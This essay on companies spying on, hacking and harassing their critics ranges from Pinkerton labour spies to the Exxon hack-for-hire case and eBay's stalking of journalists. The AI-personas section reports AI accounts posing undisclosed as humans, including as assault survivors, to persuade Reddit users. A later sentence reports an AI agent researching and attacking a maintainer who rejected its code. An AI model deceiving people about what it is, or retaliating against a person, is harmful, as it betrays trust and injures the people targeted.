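In April 1937 Pinkerton's directors voted unanimously to stop supplying information about workers' lawful attempts to organise. *Labor Spies* (2013), a history of the practice in Utah, reports that Robert Pinkerton later told *The New York Times* that the company was not proud of this work and was "delighted we're out of it", but that it had not been illegal at the time. The article also quotes the historian Robert Michael Smith's view that the hearings had caused a strong public reaction against the agencies.

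The embarrassment of exposure probably had a lot to do with the decision, but Pinkerton faced other pressures that spring. In the same month, the Supreme Court upheld the National Labor Relations Act, which protects the right to organise, and this made spying on unions legally riskier. The service had also become less useful to General Motors, one of Pinkerton's best customers, which had recognised the United Auto Workers in February. The pledge covered only lawful organising, so Pinkerton could still watch workers whom it suspected of planning crimes.

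Congress never banned the practice outright. The Senate voted 75 to 3 for a resolution condemning unfair labour practices, but such a resolution creates no offence. La Follette then introduced S. 1970, a bill that would have prohibited labour spies, professional strikebreakers, certain armed guards and the stockpiling of weapons for use in labour disputes (La Follette, 1939, *Eliminating certain oppressive labor practices affecting interstate and foreign commerce*). The attorney general supported the bill, telling senators that he was "heartily in accord" with its aims (Department of Justice, 1939, *Statement of the Attorney General*).

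By 1940, when the Senate debated the bill to protect union members from their employers, most senators were thinking about the war in Europe. Time's *The Congress Smothered in Aliens* describes how La Follette cut parts of his own bill to save the rest. Senator Robert Reynolds of North Carolina then added an amendment that would have limited foreigners to 10 per cent of the employees of any interstate business, and another that would have made it a crime to employ a Communist or a member of a Nazi organisation. The second would have required employers to investigate their workers' politics. The Senate passed the amended bill, but it did not become law.

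Janiewski argues that opponents of the New Deal, including the National Association of Manufacturers, also changed how Americans understood civil liberties. La Follette and his allies had thought of them partly as protection from oppressive employers. Their opponents defined them as protection from the state and union bosses, and this view largely won. If that is right, the committee failed to get its law passed partly because fewer people saw company spies as a threat to freedom.

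### McDonald's and London Greenpeace

The agencies of the 1930s sold employers information about their own workers. In 1989 McDonald's began sending private investigators into London Greenpeace, a group that had no workers to organise and very little money. The group, which was not connected to the international organisation Greenpeace, distributed a leaflet called "What's wrong with McDonald's?" that accused the company of harming its customers' health, its staff, animals and the environment.

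McDonald's considered the leaflet libellous and wanted to know whom to sue, which was difficult to establish because London Greenpeace was a loose group without a formal membership. The company hired two firms of investigators, and for part of the time neither firm's agents knew about the other's. As with the Burns men, some of the spies were reporting on other spies. To be accepted, the agents did some of the group's work, such as answering letters and handing out leaflets.

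McDonald's issued writs against five people in 1990. Three apologised. The other two, Helen Steel and Dave Morris, represented themselves in a trial that ran from 1994 to 1996 and became known as the McLibel case. The infiltration came to light because McDonald's had to prove that Steel and Morris had taken part in publishing the leaflet. It relied on its agents' evidence for this, so it had to identify the agents and let the defendants cross-examine them. One agent, Frances Tiller, gave evidence for the defendants.

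Steel and Morris argued that McDonald's had consented to the leaflet's publication, since its own agents had helped to distribute it. Mr Justice Bell rejected this argument and ruled in June 1997 that the leaflet had libelled McDonald's in several respects. He awarded the company damages, but also found some of the leaflet's criticisms justified, including that the company's advertising exploited children. The agents' evidence helped McDonald's win the case, but it also led to bad publicity about a multinational company spying on a handful of campaigners.

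The police had infiltrated the group before McDonald's did. In 2013 the journalists Rob Evans and Paul Lewis reported that an undercover police officer, Bob Lambert, had helped write the leaflet in the 1980s. Two campaigners later spent years in court over it, though nothing suggests that Lambert meant to create a libel case. But an infiltrator has to contribute something to be trusted, and what he contributes becomes part of what the group does.

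### Beckett Brown and TigerSwan

Much of Greenpeace's complaint against Beckett Brown International, the security firm in the Dow Chemical case, concerned taking the group's rubbish, which doesn't involve deceiving anyone inside it. The complaint also alleged attempts to place people in the organisation, but the evidence for these was thinner. The firm's records provide clearer evidence of infiltration at other groups. *Mother Jones* reported in 2008 that Beckett Brown had obtained information from inside an environmental group in Lake Charles, Louisiana, where the chemical company Condea Vista faced lawsuits over a leak.

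Greenpeace's second lawsuit failed in 2014 in the District of Columbia Court of Appeals. The court decided the case on property law, finding that Greenpeace had not shown that anyone had entered or taken something that belonged to it. Greenpeace rented its offices, and a tenant does not possess the shared parts of a building in the way a trespass claim requires. It also no longer owned the papers it had thrown away. The judges did not deny that the spying had happened or call it acceptable. A group that had lost its campaign plans to an infiltrator might have had the same trouble in court, because it had let the infiltrator in.

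Energy Transfer, the company that built the Dakota Access oil pipeline, went further in treating its opponents as an enemy force. In 2016 thousands of people camped near the Standing Rock reservation in North Dakota to oppose the pipeline, which the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe feared would pollute its water. Energy Transfer hired TigerSwan, a security firm that was founded by special forces veterans and had worked for the US military abroad. In 2017 *The Intercept*, an American news site, published internal TigerSwan documents leaked by a contractor. In one of them, TigerSwan called the protest movement "an ideologically driven insurgency with a strong religious component".

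The documents describe aerial surveillance, social media monitoring and information from people inside the protest camps. *The Intercept* later identified one infiltrator, a former Marine who had posed as a sympathiser and befriended campaigners. One TigerSwan report recommended exploiting divisions between Native and non-Native protesters, and between peaceful and violent ones, to weaken the movement. It is unclear how far anyone acted on this recommendation, but an infiltrator would have been well placed to do so.

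Energy Transfer faced real sabotage. Two activists later admitted to burning construction equipment and cutting into the pipeline's valves with torches. But they worked largely alone, and a spy in a camp of thousands would have reported mostly on people who had nothing to do with them. North Dakota's licensing board accused TigerSwan of working in the state without a security licence, and the firm eventually settled. Energy Transfer sued Greenpeace over the protests.

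### When the spy is a real member

Most of these infiltrators joined a group to spy on it, but many labour spies of the 1930s did not. Roy Williams had worked at the Graham-Paige car factory for 17 years and was, according to a union colleague, its best-liked man. His fellow members elected him recording secretary of their branch of the United Auto Workers. For the last three of those 17 years, he had also worked for Corporations Auxiliary, a detective agency. He signed a confession and lost his job.

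Agencies called this kind of recruitment "hooking". C. M. Kuhl, an operative with 14 years' experience, told the committee that he preferred married men who were short of money, ideally with wives who wanted more. He hid the purpose of the work by claiming to represent bankers, bondholders or an insurance company that wanted to know how the factory was running. Each man signed receipts for his pay and wrote reports by hand, which the agency still had if he later tried to leave. When Williams tried to leave, a manager assured him that there was nothing wrong with what he was doing.

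Williams was a sincere union member for most of his 17 years at the factory, and perhaps for all of them. He still became an infiltrator when he began secretly reporting for pay, because the members who elected him believed he worked only for them. Whether someone is an infiltrator depends on the hidden reporting, not on why they joined. A man who really believed he was writing to an insurance company is a harder case. He deceived his colleagues, but the agency deceived him too, and most of the blame belongs to the agency and its client.

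The definition does not cover every member who talks to a company. Suppose a campaigner hears another member planning to burn down a warehouse and warns the owner. The owner did not recruit the campaigner, and a single warning about a crime is not a report on the group. If the owner then offers money for a monthly account of the group's meetings and the campaigner accepts, the arrangement becomes infiltration. The original warning is still justified, but it does not justify the monthly accounts.

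Hooked members were common. The Spectator reported that, according to a former officer of one agency, the National Corporation Service, more than 200 of about 300 operatives in his records had been hooked. Groups that worry about spies tend to scrutinize newcomers, which would have missed about two-thirds of this agency's spies.

### AI personas

An AI persona is an account through which an AI system poses as a particular person, with a name, a history and opinions. A company could in principle use one to join an online campaign group, take part in its discussions and report back.

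Whether this is infiltration depends on how the persona got in. A persona that only reads a forum open to anyone is monitoring, however much it collects. It is infiltration if a private group admits the persona because it claims to be, for example, a worried local parent. This is true even if the persona never posts, because members speak in front of it while believing something false about who is there. The definition refers to a person inside the group, but an AI system posing as a parent deceives the members in the same way a detective would. Groups that are nominally private but accept everyone who clicks a button are the hardest to classify. A silent account in such a group is closer to monitoring, but it becomes an infiltrator once it starts to use its false identity to win the members' trust.

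AI systems can already pass as people in short written conversations. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had volunteers chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, and then say which was the human. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, the volunteers chose it over the real person 73 per cent of the time. Without the persona, the figure was 36 per cent. Its ability to pass therefore depended heavily on having a character to play, as an infiltrator would. Much more capable models have since replaced GPT-4.5.

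A spy may spend months in a campaign group, far longer than a five-minute conversation with a stranger. An experiment on the website Reddit came closer to those conditions. Over several months in late 2024 and early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in a forum where people ask others to change their minds. The accounts did not reveal that they were AI, and some falsely claimed to be, for example, a survivor of sexual assault or a trauma counsellor. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the accounts changed people's minds considerably more often than human commenters did, and that users never raised the suspicion that the comments were AI-written. The forum's moderators, who had not consented to the experiment, made it public in April 2025. After strong criticism, the researchers decided not to publish the results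 formally.

The experiment is good evidence that AI personas can take part in an online community for months without anybody noticing. It is weaker evidence about small groups. The Reddit forum has millions of members, most of whom do not know each other or expect to meet, and an account there needs to be convincing for only a few comments at a time. A group of 15 campaigners would expect a new member to remember last week's discussion, join a call and eventually meet in person. Current AI systems could probably remember the discussion and, increasingly, join the call.

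In January 2026 an international group of researchers warned in the journal *Science* that coordinated swarms of AI personas could enter online communities and shift their opinions by creating a false impression of agreement. This was a forecast, and none of the companies discussed here is known to have used AI personas against its critics. Human infiltrators could rarely make up a majority of a group. The two firms that McDonald's hired could place a few people in a meeting, whereas one operator with enough AI personas could supply most of an online group's members and outvote the real ones.

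Using AI personas instead of human spies would also make confessions less likely. Williams signed an affidavit, Tiller testified for the people she had spied on, and several of the La Follette Committee's witnesses were former spies. An AI persona may leave detailed logs, which a court could order a company to produce, but investigators would need to know the logs existed and obtain them before the company deleted them.

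Campaigners can still partly protect themselves by insisting on meeting new members in person. This would keep out an AI persona unless the company also hired someone to play the part, but it would exclude supporters who live far away or have good reasons to stay anonymous. It would not have stopped Roy Williams, because everyone at the factory had known him for years.

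## Hacking critics' email

Meeting new members in person doesn't protect a group's email. An infiltrator hears what people say while he is in the room, but someone who breaks into a campaigner's email account can search years of messages, including those to lawyers, donors and family. The campaigner may never find out. Computer crime laws forbid such break-ins in most countries, so a company has a strong reason not to use its own staff. It can instead pay outside hackers, a trade known as hacking for hire.

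### From client to hacker and back

Hacking for hire adds one more contractor to the chain used for other spying on critics. The client's law firm or lobbying firm hires a private investigator, who sends a list of names to a hacking firm, perhaps on another continent. The hackers break into the accounts and send what they find to the investigator, who passes it up the chain as research. The client can use it quietly to prepare for the next hearing, or someone in the chain can give it to a reporter. Once a newspaper prints a stolen email, the client's lawyers can quote the newspaper without explaining how anyone got it.

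Aviram Azari, a former Israeli policeman, is the best-documented investigator in this trade. According to *Israeli Hacker-For-Hire Sentenced To 80 Months In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2023), clients hired him to manage "Projects" that were presented as intelligence gathering but were hacking campaigns. Azari paid several groups of hackers, who sent him lists of their progress against each victim and told him when they had got into an account.

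The hackers relied on *phishing*, or tricking people into giving up their passwords. A victim receives a message that seems to come from a colleague or a service such as Google, follows a link to a fake login page, and types in a password, which goes to the hacker. This can work even if the victim's computer has no security flaw, but the message has to be convincing.

### Dark Basin

In 2017 a journalist who had received phishing messages asked for help from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that investigates digital spying. According to Citizen Lab's *Dark Basin* (2020), the messages linked to false login pages and hid the pages' addresses behind a link shortener, a service that replaces a long web address with a short one. The hackers ran their own shorteners, using software that numbered the links in sequence, so a researcher who had one link could work out the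 others. Over 16 months the researchers tracked 28 shorteners and uncovered 27,591 addresses of false login pages. Many of these web addresses contained the intended victim's email address.

The researchers concluded that a group they named Dark Basin had targeted thousands of people and hundreds of institutions on six continents. They linked it "with high confidence" to BellTroX InfoTech Services, a company in India. The phishing emails were sent during Indian working hours, but many companies keep those hours. The stronger evidence was that BellTroX employees had tested the URL shorteners with their own documents, including a CV. They had also taken credit for attack techniques on social media, posting screenshots that showed Dark Basin's links. US prosecutors had indicted BellTroX's director, Sumit Gupta, over a similar scheme in 2015, but as far as Citizen Lab knew, nobody had arrested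 him. Gupta denied wrongdoing when Reuters reached him in 2020.

Many of the targets were not critics of companies. They included banks, politicians, judges, oil executives and people who were apparently going through a divorce. Citizen Lab did identify three groups of critics:

- American organisations working on #ExxonKnew, a campaign that accuses ExxonMobil of hiding what it knew about climate change for decades.
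- Fight for the Future and Free Press, which were campaigning to keep rules requiring internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Dark Basin targeted them in July and August 2017.
- Journalists and investors who suspected wrongdoing at Wirecard, a German payments company. The investors were short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

Some of Wirecard's critics received phishing messages almost every day for months. The short sellers among them had a financial reason to attack the company, but they were right that it was a massive fraud. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, shortly after Citizen Lab published its report.

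Citizen Lab did not name a client for any of these hacking campaigns. It noticed that Dark Basin's targets were often all on one side of a dispute, which suggests a client on the other side. This narrows the list of possible clients but does not identify one, since several companies, trade groups and political allies may want the same advocacy campaign to fail.

### The campaigners against ExxonMobil

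In 2015 journalists reported that ExxonMobil's scientists had warned its executives about climate change decades earlier. In January 2016 the environmental advocate Kenny Bruno emailed a group of campaigners the agenda for a private meeting at the Manhattan office of the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charitable foundation. They planned to discuss how to convince the public that Exxon was a "corrupt institution" and whether state attorneys general might take legal action against it.

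About a month after the meeting, Kert Davies, who had attended, received an email that appeared to come from Facebook and read "Kert, you have 5 poke." More fake notifications followed over the next few days, some apparently from Twitter and LinkedIn, and Davies clicked on some of the links. Beaumont (2026), in *They wanted to hold Exxon accountable. Then they got hacked*, reports that by early March Davies was asking other campaigners whether they had received "weird emails" too.

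The hackers' later messages showed more knowledge of their targets. In some, they impersonated colleagues or lawyers involved in cases against Exxon, and in one they offered a document called "ExxonMobil (confidential).docx". They also wrote to campaigners' relatives, including at least one child. They often posed as someone with more authority than the recipient, which required knowing who deferred to whom in a loose network of campaigners. Citizen Lab concluded that someone had probably given the hackers detailed instructions, because some of what they knew would have been hard to learn from public sources.

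In March 2016 a reporter began asking about the private meeting. *The Wall Street Journal* quoted Bruno's email in April, and the *Washington Free Beacon* printed a picture of it the next day. Exxon and some Republican politicians then cited it as evidence that campaigners and state prosecutors were colluding for political ends. The campaigners had done nothing illegal by meeting, though the public had an interest in knowing that private groups were encouraging prosecutors to investigate a company. The leak gave Exxon a way to defend itself without addressing what its scientists had known.

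Hackers probably stole this email, but it could have leaked in some other way. All but two of its recipients were also Dark Basin targets, which fits a theft from one of their accounts, and US prosecutors date the start of the hacking to late 2015, before Bruno sent the email. But prosecutors also say that, around the time the email reached a lobbying firm, someone asked investigators to look into its recipients. The email could therefore have leaked first, and its recipient list could then have become a list of targets. NPR's *Climate activists were hacked* (2025) found no evidence of how the firm got the email.

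There is firmer evidence that the hackers got into some accounts. Citizen Lab found that they had reused a stolen internal email as bait for other people. Beaumont (2026) reports in *US Trial Could Reveal Who Paid Hackers To Target Exxon Climate Critics* that a Justice Department investigation later confirmed the hackers had broken into the accounts of more than 100 victims, including Exxon's critics. Reuters reporting summarised by EnergyNow (2024) gives a larger figure of more than 500 email accounts belonging to environmentalists and their allies, but this counts accounts the hackers targeted between 2015 and 2018, whether or not they got in.

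Whoever directed the hackers also seemed to be following the litigation. Citizen Lab found no phishing messages between March 2016, when the reporter started asking questions, and June 2017, when New York's attorney general accused Exxon in court of potentially misleading statements. The number rose again shortly before New York City sued the company in January 2018. However, the researchers saw only the messages that campaigners could still find in their inboxes.

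### What Azari admitted

US authorities arrested Azari when he travelled to the country in September 2019. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit computer hacking, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, and in November 2023 a federal judge sentenced him to 80 months in prison. The judge also ordered him to forfeit $4,844,968, roughly what clients had paid him for the campaigns over almost five years. The penalty was much heavier than the one Ian Kerr had faced over the construction blacklist. Azari's years in custody counted towards his sentence, and he left prison in January 2025, according to DeSmog's *Climate Denial Group Aided Legal Defense of Alleged Exxon Hacker-for-Hire* (2025).

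Azari's plea establishes that he ran a hacking operation against climate campaigners, but not who paid for it. Common Dreams' *Hacker-for-Hire Who Targeted Climate Activists* reported that he told the court, "You don't know everything," and, "There will come a day." One victim reportedly answered that if he was sorry, he should name the people who had hired him, but Azari did not name them.

The prosecutors did not name a client either. They told the judge that stolen documents had led to news stories that "appeared designed to undermine" the state investigations of Exxon, and that Exxon's lawyers had used those stories in its defence. They did not accuse the company of wrongdoing. Citizen Lab's *Jail Time for Private Detective* says the case did show that Wirecard was one of Azari's clients, and calls his punishment a partial victory because he was only a middleman.

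### The case against Amit Forlit

Amit Forlit, the private investigator awaiting trial over the same hacking, served in Shin Bet, Israel's internal security agency, before founding an investigations firm whose clients included law firms, lobbyists and hedge funds. British police arrested him at Heathrow Airport in April 2024 at the request of the United States.

Prosecutors allege that a Washington lobbying firm, which also worked for a large oil company based in Irving, Texas, had used Forlit since at least 2013. In their account, which no trial has yet tested, an executive at the firm approached him in 2015 about targeting environmental advocates. The firm chose the people it wanted to discredit, and Forlit or an associate passed their names to Azari, who hired hackers in India. NPR's *The U.S. is trying to unravel a hacking plot* (2025) reports that the list had at least 128 targets and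 that both investigators called the operation "Fox Hunt". Prosecutors say the lobbying firm then gave private documents to the oil company, and some of them appeared in the press.

One of these was an environmental lawyer's memo, which became the basis of a news story in 2017. Prosecutors say an executive at the lobbying firm emailed the story to colleagues the day it came out, with the subject line "BOOM". The firm was apparently pleased with the story, perhaps because it had helped to place it. But the email does not show that the executive knew how the memo was obtained, since a lobbyist would presumably welcome a damaging leak from any source.

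Prosecutors also allege that the lobbying firm paid Forlit's companies $16 million between 2013 and 2018. This probably covered other work besides hacking the climate campaigners, because the payments began two years before the alleged approach, though some reports treat the sum as the price of the hacking. Exxon paid DCI Group, the firm that court papers connect with the case, about $3 million for federal lobbying between 2005 and early 2016. If DCI paid Forlit $16 million, most of the money must have come from other work for Exxon, from other clients or from DCI itself. E&E News reported that Forlit also faces accusations over the theft of information about Argentina's debt, so climate campaigners may have been only part of his business.

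#### The link between Forlit and Azari

Prosecutors say they have a "strong circumstantial case" that Forlit gave Azari the list. They rely on business ties between the two men, the timing of the first attacks, and an interview Forlit gave the FBI in 2021. They concede that they have no direct messages from Forlit or his associate naming people for Azari to hack, according to the *Defence Skeleton Argument* that Forlit's lawyers filed in London in January 2025.

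Prosecutors say Forlit admitted in this interview that he had given Azari email accounts and asked him to run them through a database of hacked material. His lawyers say he did not admit to a crime. Searching stolen messages is different from ordering a new theft, and Forlit has said under oath that he "never commissioned hacking and never paid for hacking". But anyone who asks for such a search knows that the supplier deals in hacked material.

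A jury may never hear about the interview. Forlit's lawyers say the FBI invited him to the US embassy in London to discuss something else, then questioned him for about three hours without telling him that he was a suspect or that he could remain silent or consult a lawyer. The prosecutors say the interview was voluntary. If an American judge excludes it, they will have to rely more on the ties and the timing, unless the documents they have collected contain stronger evidence.

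#### Extradition and the wait for trial

Forlit's lawyers argued that he was "a form of collateral damage" in a political campaign against Exxon. The London judge, John McGarva, wrote, "I have not found the request politically motivated," according to Bloomberg Law's *Alleged Israeli Hacker Loses Bid to Block Extradition to US* (2025). DeSmog's *UK Court Paves Way for Alleged Exxon Hacker-for-Hire's Extradition to U.S* reports that the High Court refused Forlit permission to appeal on 19 March 2026. By then his argument looked even weaker because, as Clark noted, the administration that wanted him extradited was itself trying to block climate lawsuits.

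Forlit pleaded not guilty in New York in early April and was released on a $1 million bond. The evidence runs to about 1.5 million documents, and in May the judge gave prosecutors another month to hand it over, according to Inner City Press' *On Hacker Amit Forlit Linked to Exxon US Gets Discovery Extension* (2026). At a hearing on 17 April, a prosecutor referred to "individuals above Mr. Forlit". When the judge asked whether the government would charge anyone else, the prosecutor declined to comment. In mid-October Forlit was still awaiting trial, wearing an ankle monitor and staying in the New York area, according to a *New York Times* article excerpted in SEJ's *The Israeli Private Eye at the Heart of a Climate Hacking Scandal* (2026).

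### How Exxon and DCI came to be named

The indictment names neither the oil company nor the lobbying firm. DCI's name appears in a 30-page affidavit that an American prosecutor wrote for the extradition case. Most of the affidavit refers to a "D.C. lobbying firm", but one passage about the stolen memo describes emails between "DCI Group" employees. NPR could not confirm that the "D.C. lobbying firm" is DCI throughout, although the affidavit mentions only one lobbying firm.

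In the filing that named both companies, Forlit's lawyers described the American case without accepting it. They wrote that the hacking "is alleged to have been commissioned by DCI Group", a firm representing ExxonMobil. They also had a reason to name Exxon, because they could hardly argue that the prosecution was part of a campaign against the company without doing so. Some news reports have nevertheless treated the filing as Forlit's own side saying that he hacked for Exxon. It is good evidence of how his lawyers understood the charges, but poor evidence of who ordered the hacking.

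In November 2024, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the FBI had been investigating DCI (*Exxon lobbyist investigated over hack-and-leak of environmentalist emails, sources say*). NPR found no sign that the Justice Department had investigated Exxon over the hacking.

### Who can be held responsible

The table sets out what prosecutors say about each link, assuming that the unnamed companies are Exxon and DCI, and how each has responded.

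| Link | Prosecutors' account | Legal position | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil | Received private documents and cited the resulting news stories in court | Not accused of wrongdoing | Not involved in or aware of any hacking, and condemns any that took place |
| DCI Group | Chose the targets, paid Forlit's companies and passed documents to its client | Not charged | The allegations are "false and unsubstantiated"; staff and consultants have orders to obey the law |
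| Amit Forlit | Gave Azari the list of targets | Awaiting trial | Not guilty; never commissioned or paid for hacking |
| Aviram Azari | Hired hackers and supervised their work | Convicted | Admitted his crimes but did not say who hired him |

Exxon has said that it has "no knowledge of Azari". This could be true even if the prosecutors are entirely right, because in their account Azari was three steps away from the oil company.

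A long chain protects the client even if nobody in it lies. Suppose investigators have an even chance, at each link, of finding evidence against the link above. If a company hires hackers directly, investigators have a 50 per cent chance of reaching the company. With a lobbying firm and two private detectives in between, investigators need to succeed four times in a row, and the chance falls to about 6 per cent. Azari's silence is an example of how one link can stop an investigation.

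Investigators don't always have to work their way up from the hackers. The affidavit cites emails between DCI employees, so they evidently obtained some evidence from higher in the chain. Forlit could also decide to cooperate, since he faces up to 45 years in prison. But if he pleads guilty instead of going to trial, much of the evidence about who hired him may never become public.

To prove a case against the client, prosecutors would probably need to show what it knew when it received the documents. If a company's lobbyists pass it one private email from its opponents, it can reasonably assume that someone leaked it, since leaks are common in Washington. After a second or third document from its opponents' files, the company should ask where they are coming from. If it decides not to ask, it bears some moral responsibility, but its failure to ask may be the only evidence prosecutors have.

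Exxon benefited from the news stories whether or not it knew about the hacking. Its lawyers could cite them because they were public, and Azari's conviction years later did not undo any advantage the company had gained. Matt Pawa, an environmental lawyer the hackers targeted, told NPR that finding out who was responsible still mattered "so that this is not done again."

#### EDF and Greenpeace

The security department of EDF, the French power company, dealt directly with Kargus Consultants, whose computer specialist broke into a Greenpeace campaigner's computer in 2006. The specialist confessed, but EDF denied paying for hacking. In November 2011 a court in Nanterre convicted two of EDF's security staff and fined the company €1.5 million. The appeal court in Versailles cleared the company in February 2013.

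French law makes a company criminally liable only for offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf. A prosecutor who can prove that a security employee ordered a hack may therefore still have to prove that the employee was the company's representative and acted on its behalf. Investigators had the hacker's confession and a direct contract between his employer and EDF, but an appeal court still overturned EDF's conviction.

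## Discrediting and intimidating critics

When newspapers printed emails from Exxon's critics, the campaigners looked like conspirators. A company can use information about its critics to make other people distrust them, to frighten them, or to drain their money and time.

A company needs different information for each aim. To discredit a critic, it looks for something embarrassing, such as an affair or an undisclosed donor, which may be unrelated to the criticism. To frighten a critic, it needs a home address, a daily routine or the names of relatives, and it usually lets the critic know it has them without telling the public. To exhaust a campaign group, it benefits from knowing how much money the group has, who its allies are, and which of its statements a court might find false.

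### General Motors and Ralph Nader

General Motors hired private investigators to find evidence about Ralph Nader's personal life that might discredit him, according to the American Museum of Tort Law's *Nader v. General Motors Corp., 1970*. Nader founded the museum, but the instructions given to the investigators support its account. He was a little-known lawyer of 31 when his book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in November 1965. It accused car makers of neglecting safety and opened with the Corvair, a General Motors car that he said could easily go out of control. The company was already facing about a hundred lawsuits over the Corvair.

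Those instructions went through a Washington lawyer to Vincent Gillen, a former FBI agent who ran a detective agency. Gillen told his staff to find out "what makes [Nader] tick" and listed things to check, including his politics, friends, drinking and sex life. The detectives told Nader's friends and former colleagues that they were vetting him for a job, which made intrusive questions seem normal. The questions themselves could also do damage, because a friend who was asked about Nader's prejudices might start to wonder about them.

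Nader said he also received harassing phone calls at home, and that women he didn't know approached him in shops and tried to lure him into compromising situations. General Motors denied any part in this, and nobody has proved who was responsible.

In February 1966 Nader testified about car safety before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut. Detectives followed him into a Senate office building, and the press found out. In March, General Motors admitted to a "routine investigation", which it said was meant to establish whether Nader was working for lawyers who were suing over the Corvair. This was a fair question, since readers of his book would have wanted to know if he stood to gain from the lawsuits. But the detectives also asked about his sex life, which was unnecessary for that purpose.

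Ribicoff called the company's president, James Roche, to a hearing on 22 March. Roche apologised to Nader and said he had not known about the investigation when it began. He denied that the company had used women to entrap Nader. The senators also questioned Gillen, whose detectives had found nothing to discredit Nader. The hearing made Nader famous, and in September Congress passed a federal law on car safety. The scandal probably helped the bill, though Congress had been working on car safety before the investigation became public.

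#### The ruling of 1970

Nader sued General Motors, partly for invasion of privacy. The company asked the courts to dismiss the privacy claims before trial, so the judges had to assume his allegations were true. In *Nader v. General Motors Corp.* (1970), the New York Court of Appeals applied the law of the District of Columbia, where most of the alleged conduct took place. It held that gathering information about a person is not in itself an invasion of privacy. Nader had to show that the company intruded on him to get confidential information it could not have learned by ordinary inquiry or observation.

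| Alleged conduct | Invasion of privacy? | The court's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning acquaintances and disparaging Nader to them | No | He had presumably told them these things himself; the remedy for disparagement is a defamation claim |
| Sending women to proposition him | No | The aim was not to obtain private information |
| Threatening and harassing calls | No | The same |
| Tapping his telephone and eavesdropping | Yes | General Motors accepted that this would be an invasion of privacy if it had happened |
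| Following him in public | Possibly | It depends on how intrusive the surveillance was, as when an agent allegedly got close enough in a bank to see which banknotes he withdrew |

The court said that Nader could cite the calls and the women in a separate claim, which is harder to prove, that General Motors had deliberately caused him emotional distress. Judge Breitel agreed that the case should go ahead but objected to sorting the allegations this way before a trial. He thought Nader would find it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to show that the company had meant to make him unhappy rather than just to dig up something disgraceful. A company running one campaign against one critic could therefore escape liability for much of it, because each act fell under a different rule.

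Breitel also suggested that a company might invade someone's privacy through exhaustive "monitoring and cataloguing of acts normally disconnected and anonymous". A file of old tweets and photographs fits that description quite well. But under the majority's rule, a file like Madison Square Garden's would probably not invade privacy if it held only public material.

General Motors settled with Nader in August 1970 for $425,000 without admitting wrongdoing, and he used the money to fund more campaigning. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether anyone had tapped his telephone.

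### eBay and the Steiners

David and Ina Steiner run EcommerceBytes, a newsletter for online sellers, from Natick, Massachusetts. In 2019 they wrote about the pay of eBay's chief executive, Devin Wenig, and about the company's legal dispute with Amazon. Wenig messaged his communications chief, Steve Wymer, that if they were ever going to "take [Ina Steiner] down", this was the time. Wymer told Jim Baugh, eBay's head of security, that she needed to get "burned down".

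In August 2019 Baugh's team began sending deliveries to the Steiners' home. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors said these included live cockroaches and spiders, a funeral wreath and a bloody pig mask. Michigan Public (2024) also lists a book about surviving the death of a spouse. The team sent threatening messages online and mailed pornographic magazines in David Steiner's name to a neighbour. The magazines were meant to discredit him with his neighbours, but most of the campaign was meant to frighten the couple.

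Members of the team then flew to Massachusetts to follow the Steiners, and planned to break into their garage and fit a tracking device to their car. They carried false documents that presented the couple as a threat to eBay's executives, in case the police stopped them. They also planned for an eBay employee to offer the Steiners help in stopping the harassment, hoping that the couple would be grateful, write more kindly about eBay, and help it identify an anonymous commenter who criticised the company. So the team was using intimidation partly to gather more information.

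The Steiners noticed the cars following them, and the local police traced a rental car to the team. Seven people pleaded guilty. A judge sentenced Baugh to 57 months in prison and David Harville, another security manager, to 24 months. Prosecutors did not charge Wenig or Wymer, who both denied knowing about the harassment. An executive might say "Take her down" and mean a rebuttal or a complaint to an editor, but Baugh could treat the phrase as permission for harassment, and his superiors could later say they had not meant that.

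In January 2024 eBay itself entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charges if the company keeps to certain terms. eBay admitted six felony offences and paid $3 million, the legal maximum. The money went to the US Treasury, not to the Steiners, as Shopifreaks' *eBay finally settles the EcommerceBytes cyberstalking case for $55.7M* points out.

The Steiners sued in 2021, alleging a conspiracy to "stifle their reporting on eBay", according to Fortune (2026). They dropped their claims against five of the security defendants in exchange for testimony against the executives. The two sides announced a settlement in February 2026, days before jury selection, but could not agree on its written terms. The judge reopened the case and set a trial for January 2027, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

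In a final settlement in July 2026, eBay agreed to pay the couple $46.15 million, more than 15 times its criminal penalty. Wenig agreed to pay them $2 million, and two other former executives, Wendy Jones and Wymer, agreed to pay $500,000 and $50,000 respectively. eBay and Wenig also promised $7 million to charities, bringing the total to $55.7 million. The deal includes a public statement by eBay and imposes no confidentiality restrictions, according to Insurance Journal's *eBay Settles Couple's Harassment, Stalking Claims for $55.7 Million* (2026). It also means no jury will decide how much the executives knew.

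The team's methods were clumsy and required many people, seven of whom became defendants. An AI agent can now research and attack a critic without a team, as one did in 2026 to a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code.

### Lawsuits against critics

Lawsuits are harder to judge than harassment such as posting cockroaches to a journalist, because companies have a right to go to court and a campaigner may really have libelled a company or helped to damage its property. But defending a lawsuit is expensive even for someone who wins, and a large company can afford many more lawyers than a small charity. Campaigners call a suit that a company brings to silence them a "strategic lawsuit against public participation" (SLAPP), and some jurisdictions have laws that let judges dismiss such suits early.

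A company can also use a lawsuit to get information about its critics. In the United States, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other before trial, a process called *discovery*, and can subpoena people who are not part of the case. A company could subpoena a group's donor list or its messages to politicians, which it might otherwise get only from an infiltrator or a hacker.

#### OpenAI's subpoenas

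Elon Musk, who helped found the AI company OpenAI as a nonprofit and now runs a competitor, sued to stop it from becoming a for-profit business. OpenAI countersued, accusing him of harassing the company through press statements, social media posts, legal claims and a sham offer to buy it. In August 2025 the judge ruled that Musk had to face the countersuit, according to Malay Mail (2025). OpenAI then had a legal reason to look for evidence that Musk was secretly behind other attacks on it.

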